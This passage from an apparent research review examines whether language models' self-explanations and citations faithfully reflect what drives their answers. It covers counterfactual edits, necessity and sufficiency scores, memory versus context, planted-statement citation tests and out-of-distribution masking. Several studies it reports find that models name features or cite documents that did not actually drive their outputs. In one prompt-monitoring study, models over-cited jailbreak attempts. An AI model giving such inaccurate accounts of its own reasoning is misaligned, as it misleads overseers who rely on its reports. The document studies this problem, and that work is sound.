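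Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the counterfactual test on ten newer open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews from ERASER, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer with 3 percent of its rewrites and the largest with 82 percent. For Qwen, the figure was 17 percent for the smallest model and 94 percent for the largest. Across all their experiments, each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

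Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. But this may reflect their writing ability more than their knowledge of themselves. A model can pass the test by writing a glowing review, which any competent classifier would label positive, without knowing what led to its first answer. Madsen and colleagues had acknowledged that a model could be consistent in this way just by imitating human judgment well in both steps.

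Another variant comes closer to testing the words a model names. Kalyvas and colleagues had the model list the words behind its answer and then rewrite the text by changing only those words. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews fell from 94 to 83 percent, meaning the edits had less effect on the model's answer. The explanations nevertheless looked more convincing, because more of the edits fell within the evidence that humans had marked.

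### Training models to name influential words

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka tried to improve such explanations through training. Nobody knows the truly faithful explanation for a given answer, so they built approximate ones from removal tests. They replaced each word w of an input x with "[REDACTED]" in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer y fell:

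influence of w = p(y | x) − p(y | x with w redacted)

This is comprehensiveness for a single word. The word with the largest influence became the reference answer for attribution, and the text with that word blanked out became the one for redaction. For counterfactuals, the model supplied a replacement word that would favour its second most likely answer.

Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, with 50,000 of these examples for each combination of task and style. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, decide whether one sentence implies another, and assign news headlines to topics. Their prompts had no "unknown" option, so an explanation passed only if the edit made the model switch to another label. The table shows the percentage of the larger model's one-word explanations that passed before and after training.

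| Task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tweets | 14.0 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 59.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 17.7 → 29.9 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 24.3 → 19.2 |
| Headlines | 18.5 → 28.1 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Across both models, the score rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training the models on the correct labels instead, without explanations, made them much better at the tasks but raised most of these scores little or not at all.

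The pass rate of 25.5 percent is not far below the maximum possible. Tweets have only two possible labels, so if redacting the most influential word doesn't change the label, redacting any other single word won't either. In a sample of training tweets, redacting that word changed the label for only 30 percent with the larger model and 34 percent with the smaller one. For most tweets, the label doesn't depend on any single word. After training, the smaller model reached 30 percent, fairly close to its limit, although training changed the model and may have changed the limit too.

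The gains for counterfactuals are less certain. Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the instructions, for example by changing two words instead of one. On tweets, this left 1,072 of the larger model's 5,000 counterfactuals before training and 4,516 after, so the two scores describe largely different sets of tweets. Attribution doesn't have this problem, since most explanations were valid both before and after training.

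Training on one style also seemed to improve others. After the larger model was trained to list important words in tweets, it also became better at redacting and rewriting them. But the exclusions left only 175 valid redactions, and only one in the same test on headlines. Transfer between tasks was clearest for attribution, where training on tweets raised the pass rate by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. However, after attribution training on headlines, the larger model's accuracy at assigning topics fell from 81.5 to 59.7 percent, a drop that Doi and colleagues do not consider significant.

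Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found larger gains with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models on choices that followed random preferences, such as how much ceiling height matters when buying a flat, without stating those preferences. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from their choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choices those examples did not cover.

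*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the models may have learned facts about their own preferences and recited them, without access to the process behind a particular decision. This matters for claims about introspection, but less to someone who only wants to know which features will change the answer, because an accurate report is useful however the model produced it.

A model can also learn to predict the result of a removal test. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict whether removing part of the prompt, such as a hint, would change an answer, and what the new answer would be. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than a different model learned to explain them.

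### Necessity and sufficiency as rates

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, applied the approach to recent commercial models and named features. They tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. They ran GPT-5.4 with no, low, medium and high reasoning effort and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of eight, so GPT-5.4 makes up half of every average.

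There were two tasks, each with 100 synthetic inputs. In advisor recommendation, the model read a client profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In prompt monitoring, it scored the risk of a user's request from 1 to 5. Each request combined an ordinary question with three or four risky segments from eight categories, including profanity, illegal advice and attempts to get around a model's safety rules (jailbreaks).

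Along with its decision, each model ranked the three features that had influenced it most, using names from a fixed list. The prompt gave the models rough criteria for importance, including "if this feature were different, would the outcome change?" and whether the feature alone would determine the outcome.

For each feature f, Pawar and colleagues made two edits and ran each edited input three times. The scores are simple rates:

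necessity of f = trials in which changing f changes the decision / valid trials

sufficiency of f = trials in which keeping only f preserves the decision / valid trials

To measure necessity, the researchers replaced one of a client's features with the most different valid value, such as the opposite end of the income scale, or deleted one risky segment in the monitoring task. For example, if changing a client's age leads to a different advisor in two of three trials, age has a necessity score of 2/3. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the other 17 client features with "[UNKNOWN]" but kept the list of advisors. In the monitoring task, they kept only the ordinary question and one risky segment. Higher sufficiency scores are better, unlike in ERASER.

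Both scores treat all changes alike, so a fall in the risk score from 5 to 4 counts as much as a fall from 5 to 1. They also test features one at a time, so three features that determine the advisor only in combination could each have a sufficiency of zero.

### How well the rankings matched

Pawar and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each ranking with the measured scores. With three features and no ties, the correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. The table shows the mean correlation for each model, excluding responses in which all three scores were equal.

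| Model | Advisor: necessity | Advisor: sufficiency | Monitoring: necessity | Monitoring: sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
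| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

The correlations are all positive, though most are modest, so the rankings contain some information. No ranking could have matched both measures perfectly, because necessity and sufficiency often put the same three features in different orders. In the advisor task, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

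A model can also order its three features correctly but leave out a more important one. Pawar and colleagues therefore compared the lowest-scoring cited feature with the highest-scoring uncited feature. The uncited feature had higher necessity in 57.6 percent of advisor responses and higher sufficiency in 58.1 percent. For prompt monitoring, the figures were 25.8 and 8.9 percent.

Results on the two tasks differ partly because a client profile has 15 uncited features, while a monitoring prompt usually has at most one. Ties probably also kept the 8.9 percent low. Few segments reproduced the exact risk score on their own (the third-ranked feature had an average sufficiency of 0.042), and when a cited and an uncited feature both score zero, the uncited one does not count as higher.

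Three trials are also very few for comparing the best of 15 uncited features with the worst of three cited ones. Suppose a model cites exactly the right features, and in each trial, changing a cited feature changes the decision with probability 0.7, while changing any other feature does so with probability 0.3. If the trials are independent, some uncited feature will still outscore the weakest cited one in about 66 percent of responses. Repeated trials of these models probably agree more often than independent trials would, which would reduce the effect, but chance could still account for part of the 57.6 percent.

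The results are less severe when features are compared in groups. The three client features that the models cited had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited ones. Sufficiency was almost equal, at 0.264 and 0.261. Pawar and colleagues picked the uncited features after seeing their scores, which favours the uncited group. The models generally named influential features, but some that they left out were about as influential.

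Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, reached a similar conclusion using thousands of choices rather than a few trials per feature. GPT-5-mini and three smaller models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools, each described by four attributes. From these choices, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. The weights predicted 80 percent of new choices, but the attribute that a model named as most important had the largest estimated effect only 61 percent of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

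In prompt monitoring, the models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the score more. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may emphasise the risks that seem most critical. A reviewer who relied on the citations would misjudge what drives the scores.

### Reasoning effort

The more GPT-5.4 reasoned, the less often it left out a feature that had higher sufficiency than one it cited. In the advisor task, such omissions fell from 76 percent of responses without reasoning to 60, 48 and 40 percent at low, medium and high effort. In prompt monitoring, they fell from 25 to 12, 9 and 3 percent.

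The order of the cited features improved less steadily. In the advisor task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort. More reasoning seems to help GPT-5.4 choose which features to name, but not always to rank them. Reasoning can also change the decision, and with it the influence of each feature, so the better match may not come from a better explanation of the same decision.

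### How the edit changes the score

A necessity score depends on what replaces the original feature. Pawar and colleagues compared several replacements using Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the advisor task, contrasting values gave average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 for the first, second and third cited features. Replacing the values with "[UNKNOWN]" gave lower scores in the same order: 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254.

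Near-identical values made a bigger difference. These replacements moved an income only to the next bracket and swapped a risky segment for another of the same kind, such as one insult for another. In a separate set of advisor cases, necessity for the top-ranked feature was 0.573 with contrasting values and 0.412 with near-identical ones. In prompt monitoring, it fell from 0.706 to 0.311, which left it almost indistinguishable from the second and third ranks, at 0.331 and 0.307.

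The scores should drop somewhat if the models respond to the content of a feature, because a similar value preserves most of that content. But the remaining scores are surprisingly high. Exchanging one risky segment for another of the same category still changed the risk score in nearly a third of trials. The segments may have differed in seriousness, or the models may be sensitive to wording.

### The missing reruns

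Pawar and colleagues describe three trials for every edited input but report no repeats of the original decision, which would have shown how much it varies without an edit. While designing the prompt, they repeated unedited inputs only to see whether the explanations changed. Even with the fixed list of names, about 24 percent of the positions in the ranking held a different feature when they ran the same input again.

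This omission can distort the scores considerably if a model is undecided. Suppose it chooses advisor A in 60 percent of runs and advisor B in 40 percent, and the one recorded decision is B. An edit with no effect would have an average necessity of 0.6. This would raise the scores of all 18 features equally, but the added noise would weaken the correlations and let more uncited features outscore cited ones by chance. The models' rankings may therefore be somewhat better than the results suggest. Three reruns of each client profile would have added few runs to the 108 that two edits of 18 features require.

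Pawar and colleagues used a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely token at each step. This reduces variation, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that hardware effects can still change the output. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining variation on 150 tasks that require a model to call software functions correctly. Over ten runs at temperature 0, Gemini 3.5 Flash switched between success and failure on only 2.7 percent of the tasks. Choosing among 13 advisors could well be less stable, because several may be equally suitable for a client.

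Reruns alone would not be a sufficient baseline, because harmless edits can change answers too. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1 percent of the answers, so the result of the gender swap is no evidence that gender in particular mattered. They also tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, using two Llama models. The edit's effect exceeded the variation between reruns in 14 combinations, but in 12 of those it did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

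In Pawar and colleagues' work on prompt monitoring, the closest test to such a paraphrase replaces one risky segment with another of the same category. For the top-ranked feature, this changed the risk score in 31 percent of trials, compared with 71 percent when the replacement was a contrasting segment. If sensitivity to wording caused all of the same-category changes, it would account for almost half of the feature's apparent necessity.

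## When the answer survives the loss of its evidence

Sometimes removing the evidence changes nothing. Suppose that a researcher deletes sentences 2 and 3 from the museum text and the model still answers "Norway". The tempting conclusion is that the model never used those sentences. Written out, the argument is:

1. With the full context, the model answers "Norway".
2. Without sentences 2 and 3, it still answers "Norway".
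3. If those sentences had influenced the first answer, removing them would have changed it.
4. Therefore, they did not influence the first answer.

The first two premises are observations, which a researcher can check by repeating both runs and comparing the answer's probability as well as its wording. The third is an assumption about causes, and it is often false. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) criticises the same assumption in experiments that alter parts of a neural network. If an effect disappears when a supposed cause is removed, that is good evidence of causation. But if the effect remains, the supposed cause may still have contributed, because something else may also have been sufficient to produce the effect. Such experiments therefore miss causes whenever there are several sufficient ones.

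*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless makes the third premise its standard for a valid citation. It scores a document by how much the probability of a statement falls when the document is removed. In its example, an assistant that makes regulatory decisions may cite a paragraph only if the decision would change without it. This test shows whether the decision depends on that one paragraph. But if two paragraphs state the same rule, both citations fail, even if the assistant had no other way of knowing the rule.

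### Four explanations for an unchanged answer

Even if the model's answer is stable and the researcher has made no mistake, "Norway" could survive the deletion for several reasons:

- Other text carries the same information. A seventh sentence might say that the architect spent her childhood in Norway, which makes the evidence redundant.
- The model already knew the answer from its training, perhaps because the museum is famous.
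- The question gives the answer away, as in "In which country did the museum's Norwegian architect grow up?"
- The model used sentences 2 and 3 while they were there and fell back on its memory when they were gone.

When a test removes evidence, it is easy to overlook copies of the answer left in the surrounding text or in the question itself. *Cited but Unused* describes an experiment that replaces a value, often a year, in all the retrieved passages and asks the question again. If the model repeats the original value, the experiment counts the answer as coming from memory. At first, the program edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage that now contained "2029" could still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics". The original value was still visible in a title or in the question in 31 to 95 percent of the cases first attributed to memory. Editing the titles and excluding questions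 that contained the value lowered the memory rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

### The no-context baseline

The simplest extra measurement is to ask the question without any context. If the model can't answer, neither its memory nor the question was enough, and the remaining text probably explains why the answer didn't change when the selected evidence was removed. The researcher can find the responsible text by removing other sentences along with the selection.

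If the model does answer "Norway", it may have remembered the answer or inferred it from the question's wording. To find out which, the researcher can keep the wording but ask about an invented museum and architect. A model that still answers "Norway" is responding to the wording, since it can't remember a museum that doesn't exist.

However, the baseline shows only what the model could have done without the text. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without context for 220 claims. When the passages gave a different value, it followed them for 191 of these claims (87 percent) and kept the original for the other 29. Among the 205 claims whose value it could not produce without context, it kept the original for 6. The model was therefore over four times as likely to keep the original value when it could produce that value without context.

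Testing a model with an empty context can also overstate how much it relies on memory when text is present. Jeripity Venkata describes a model that has learned who directed *The Dark Knight* but may fail to say so after an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. In earlier work he cites, six models did not use the answer they had learned in more than 60 percent of such cases. The baseline is therefore worth running twice, once with no text and once with irrelevant text of the same length, similar to the random contexts that Creswell and Shanahan used.

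*Cited but Unused* also tests whether probabilities can identify answers that came from memory without rerunning the model on edited context. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without context. They correctly ranked a claim from memory against one from the passages about 79 percent of the time, averaged over six models, where guessing would give 50 percent. For claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce unaided, this fell to 65 percent. The signals mostly detected whether the model could produce a claim without the passages, which is a poor guide to whether it used them.

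### What input edits cannot separate

Some explanations predict the same answer to every possible input. Imagine two programs that both have "Norway" stored in memory:

- Program A looks for the answer in the text and turns to its memory only if the text doesn't contain one.
- Program B takes the answer from its memory, then checks the text and changes the answer only if the text contradicts it.

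Programs A and B both answer "Norway" with the original text and when sentences 2 and 3 are missing. Both answer "France" when "Lyon" replaces "Trondheim". No edit can distinguish the programs, because they give the same output for every text. But Program A used sentences 2 and 3 to produce its original answer, while Program B used memory.

The table shows what three further measurements would reveal about the museum answer, assuming that the model indicates when it has no basis for an answer.

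| Source of the original "Norway" | Question without context | Same wording, invented museum, no context | "Lyon" replaces "Trondheim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 7 | No answer | No answer | "Norway" |
| The question's wording | "Norway" | "Norway" | "Norway" or "France" |
| Memory, with the text ignored | "Norway" | No answer | "Norway" |
| Memory, checked against the text (Program B) | "Norway" | No answer | "France" |
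| Sentences 2 and 3, with memory as a fallback (Program A) | "Norway" | No answer | "France" |

Unlike deletion, changing a fact can rule out a model that ignores the text. But the last two rows are identical. Real models also provide probabilities, which might differ between these two cases, but interpreting the difference would require knowing how each kind of model behaves.

This affects the main result of *Cited but Unused*, that between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the tested claims came from memory, depending on the model. A model like Program B would follow the altered passages, so the experiment would count its answers as coming from the text. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have used the original passage but reject an implausible replacement. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6 percent of cases when the new year was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3 percent when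 it was 120 to 200 years off. *Cited but Unused* acknowledges that its figures are better described as resistance to contradicting evidence.

Philosophers call Program A's situation preemption, meaning that one cause produces the outcome and prevents a second from doing so. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whom a lender rejects because she is a woman. She also has bad credit, but the lender rejects her before checking it. If Alice had been a man, the lender would have found the bad credit and rejected the application anyway. Comparing only the outcomes therefore suggests that her gender made no difference.

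The paper solves this by holding an intermediate step fixed, a method it takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Alice did not actually fail a credit check. If that stays true while her gender changes, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. The same method could distinguish the two programs, but it requires control over what happens between the input and the answer.

### When a model learns the evidence

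*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, tests how attribution scores change when a model learns the information in its context. The researchers used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of documents, and trained models on only the first collection. For each question, they selected three relevant passages from each collection and used GPT-4o to combine all six into one document.

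The training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy without any context from 42.2 to 76.6 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 percent. The researchers then compared how four methods scored the passages before and after training. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM measure how the probability of the response changes when parts of the context are missing. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context.

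The scores from the first three methods fell after training, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. The information in the passages had not changed, but the model relied on them less. A low removal score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content. According to the paper, the same problem affects SelfCite, whose reward depends partly on how much the probability falls when the cited sentences are removed.

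The researchers also measured how the passages affected each model's accuracy before training. Their two measures, utility and removal impact, are equivalent to Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but use accuracy instead of confidence. Utility is the share of the context's benefit that remains with only the top k passages, and removal impact is the share lost without those passages. The table shows the results for the highest-ranked passage on Qwen3-32B.

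| Method that ranked the passages | Utility | Removal impact |
|---|---:|---:|
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 |

ContextCite's top passage alone preserved 57 percent of the benefit of the context, yet removing it reduced that benefit by only 7 percent, probably because the other five passages often contained enough information too. What the model remembered from training is a less likely explanation, because the measures subtract the accuracy the model achieved without context. The results for Llama are less reliable. For three of the four methods, every score is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the full context helped with very few additional questions.

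The researchers combined the two measures by taking the square root of their product. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine comparisons across models and values of k.

Another measure compares each method's ranking of the passages before and after training, giving most weight to the top of the list. Identical rankings score 1, and the results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest results are close to chance.

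The paper treats this instability as a failure, on the grounds that a passage contributing to an answer should still contribute after training. But if training makes the model rely more on memory, a faithful selection should change. The training may also have altered the model in other ways, and the study does not compare it with a model trained on unrelated text.

Finally, the researchers tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training collection. They used only questions that the model could answer without context after training but not before. Half of the passages came from the training collection, so guessing would label about 50 percent correctly, and the best method labelled just 52 percent correctly. This is strong evidence that the scores do not indicate whether a passage was in the model's training data. It is weaker evidence about where answers come from,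 since a model can use a passage it was trained on or ignore a new one.

### Planted statements and the 57 percent figure

Citations allow a different kind of test, in which the answer stays the same but the citation changes. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024, published 2025) call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the claim, and causally influenced it.

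The second condition makes this definition stricter than the definition of a faithful selection. If the word "Norwegian" led the model to answer "Norway", selecting sentence 5 would be faithful, but citing it would not, because the sentence doesn't support the answer.

Wallat and colleagues infer from their definition that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should either write a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as other evidence or its memory. An unchanged answer is therefore compatible with a faithful citation. They did not test this inference, because that would require a better understanding of the model's internal processes.

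The second consequence is that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a Cohere model designed to cite sources. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved documents. They then took a short statement from each answer, typically about four tokens long, added it to the end of another document and asked the question again.

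In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. When "Carl Weathers" was added to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer and cited that passage alongside its two original sources.

| Document that received the statement | Tests | Original statement reappeared | Planted document cited | Share of reappearing statements |
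|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The 57 percent figure comes from one condition of one test on one model. It measures how often a citation followed words the researchers planted, so it is not a general rate of unfaithful citation. Wallat and colleagues encourage the broader reading by writing in their abstract that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* applies the figure to current citation systems in general.

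The percentages also cover only answers in which the original statement reappeared, because Wallat and colleagues could not compare citations for a statement that was no longer there. Dividing the 273 citations by all 702 tests gives a rate of 39 percent. Khan and Bhuyan, who used smaller models, kept every case. In their tests, the chosen words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nothing had been planted, so a reappearance did not show that the planting had any effect. Their models cited a random document without planted words only 17 times in 7,625 cases. Stray citations are therefore unlikely to explain the 12 percent in the random condition, although Khan and Bhuyan tested different models.

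Citing a planted document would be reasonable if it contained enough information to answer the question. Wallat and colleagues checked this for the 679 cases in which the model had cited one. Given only the planted document, the model reproduced the statement in 115 cases (17 percent). Given only the documents it had originally cited for it, the model did so in 261 cases (38 percent). The difference suggests that most planted documents did not contain the claim. The second figure is still surprisingly low, and Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may be unstable or its original citations unfaithful.

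Their main caveat is that inserting the statement may change how the model answers. The test assumes that the model still takes the same information from the same places. If it instead takes the name "Carl Weathers" from the Nixon passage in the second run, citing that passage partly reflects what it did, and the original citations could have been faithful too. Khan and Bhuyan suggest a related explanation for their result, since their prompt told the model to use only the passages and the planted passage now contained the words of the answer. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

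### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine the steps that input edits don't reveal by taking measurements inside the model. Van Dort and Heuss did this in a June 2026 study by copying internal values between runs with relevant documents and runs with irrelevant ones.

The question asks for the capital of Uganda, and one document states that it is Kampala. The question is identical in both runs, but the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question depends on the document before it. Copying this representation from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Editing the text could not have isolated this step, because the word was the same in both runs.

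The researchers could also change citations without changing answers. Strengthening the components that promote citing by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with a negligible effect on answer accuracy. Weakening a set of necessary components by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. These results support the idea that citing and answering are partly separate processes, though probably not fully, because strengthening the same components on HotpotQA also raised answer accuracy from 55 to 64 percent.

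However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they cannot say whether "Kampala" came from the document or from memory. Finding out would require something like the fixed credit check in Alice's case. A researcher would have to find the components that retrieve the answer from memory, hold them at their values from the original run, and then remove the evidence. "Norway" would disappear for Program A, because its memory had not been active, but would remain for Program B.

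Such an experiment would be difficult even with full access to the model. Mueller's objection also applies inside the network, where one component may be able to replace another. Tracing influence step by step has another problem, which Mueller illustrates with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. He ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, evidence can change an internal value, and that value can affect the answer, without the answer depending on the evidence.

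## Edited inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a researcher replaces sentences 2 and 3 of the museum text with mask symbols, and the model's confidence in "Norway" falls from 0.90 to 0.35. The loss of the facts about the architect could explain the fall. But the row of symbols in the middle of the text could also explain it, if the training data contained nothing similar.

Covering two irrelevant sentences of similar length gives a rough estimate of this second effect. If confidence then falls to 0.60, the symbols alone can lower it by 0.30, and a comprehensiveness score of 0.55 probably overstates the importance of the evidence. Subtracting 0.30 from 0.55 gives 0.25, but this correction is right only if the two effects add up.

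Sufficiency tests usually produce inputs less like the training data than comprehensiveness tests do, because they remove more text. At ERASER's smallest cut-off, the comprehensiveness test removes 1 percent of the tokens and the sufficiency test removes 99 percent.

### Lost information or a strange input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with an image classifier that labelled 76.68 percent of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks that they trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels contained enough information to classify most of the images correctly.

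Hooker and colleagues showed how edited inputs unlike the training data can mislead a test of explanations. They used an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Removing features in that order still quickly lowered the accuracy of a model trained on complete data, so the ranking looked good. They concluded that without retraining, one cannot tell whether performance falls because the edit removed information or because the edited inputs come from a different distribution.

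Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that such inputs are a problem but reject this account of why. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing part of the input is unambiguously what changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model. Hooker and colleagues' retrained networks are also different models, and they may have learned to use pixels that the original network ignored.

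This reply shows that the edit caused the change. But a researcher who reports comprehensiveness also wants to know whether losing the evidence caused it, which is a reasonable question about a single trained model. Deleting two sentences removes the same words as replacing them with mask symbols, so if confidence falls to 0.70 after deletion and to 0.35 after masking, the missing words can't explain the difference. Hase and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their experiments.

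### Accidents of training

Their own argument concerns what people take a score to mean. It has five steps:

1. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat parts of the input as evidence.
2. The score depends on the model's output for an edited input.
3. If the training data contained nothing like the edited input, the data did little to determine that output. The random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings had much more influence.
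4. The score therefore partly reflects these accidents of training.
5. So it tells people something other than what they expect.

Hase and colleagues call such a score "socially misaligned". They take the term from Jacovi and Goldberg, who used it to describe shortcomings of pipelines that select evidence and then predict from it.

To illustrate the third step, they imagine a BERT model (a small language model from before the chatbot era) that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask symbol. Because each input has only one word, the edited input is always just the mask symbol, which never occurred in the classification data.

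Suppose two copies of this classifier, with different random starting weights, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The first gives the mask symbol 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

The first step is plausible, but Hase and colleagues didn't survey anyone. They imagine a typical person who has heard that these scores identify features "important" to a decision. An auditor may instead want to know how the deployed model behaves, including any accidental behavior, and *ICE* defends testing the unmodified model for this reason.

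Random starting weights can also change the scores for legitimate reasons. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that rely on different words, and a faithful score should then differ between them. The objection applies only to differences caused by the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

The third step depends on what counts as training. BERT first learns general language by filling in masked words, so it has seen the mask symbol many times and learned that the symbol stands for an unknown word. Hase and colleagues count only the later stage as training, when the model learns its specific task. The classifier in their example learned nothing in that stage about how the symbol relates to sentiment, but its output for the symbol isn't entirely accidental.

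### Five replacement rules

Hase and colleagues then measured how much the replacement rule matters. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another (SNLI). For each combination they trained ten models with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens in five ways:

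- Attention masking leaves the tokens in place but prevents the model from reading them.
- Marginalisation has another language model propose words for the gaps and combines the predictions for ten such versions.
- The mask symbol replaces each removed token.
- Deletion closes the gap, which makes the text shorter.
- A zero vector replaces the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

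Hase and colleagues applied every rule to the same randomly chosen tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each rule made the input. Attention masking and the mask symbol did best. The better of these two beat the third-best rule by at most 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on film reviews, and marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule.

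The poor result for marginalisation is surprising because it produces the most natural text. One possible reason is that the proposed words add false information. If a reviewer calls a film "dull" and the second model fills the gap with "great", the sentence reads well but supports the wrong answer.

The comparison was also uneven. Hase and colleagues removed only one random set of tokens from each text for marginalisation, which takes far more computation than the other four rules. For those four, they removed ten different random sets and took the majority prediction, so a word missing from one version could appear in another. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, because it also depends on what information each rule leaves or adds.

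### Training on incomplete texts

Their proposed solution, counterfactual training, adds edited inputs to the training data. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. A BERT model trained this way on SNLI was up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts than an ordinary one. With this training, the choice of replacement rule hardly mattered, though attention masking still outperformed zero vectors by 2.23 points when 80 percent of the tokens were missing.

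Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points over six datasets. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.46 points on Evidence Inference to a gain of 0.06 on FEVER.

Hase and colleagues defend keeping the original label, even though the deleted words may have been the reason for it. They argue that an ideal model would learn to allow for the missing words. If the remaining words usually appear in positive reviews, the model should lean towards "positive" without being certain.

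They then compared ordinary and counterfactually trained BERT models on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The table gives the results for random search, which tries up to 1,000 random selections of a given size and keeps the one with the best score. This makes it a search for high-scoring evidence, not a random baseline. The scores are changes in confidence, in percentage points, averaged over several selection sizes.

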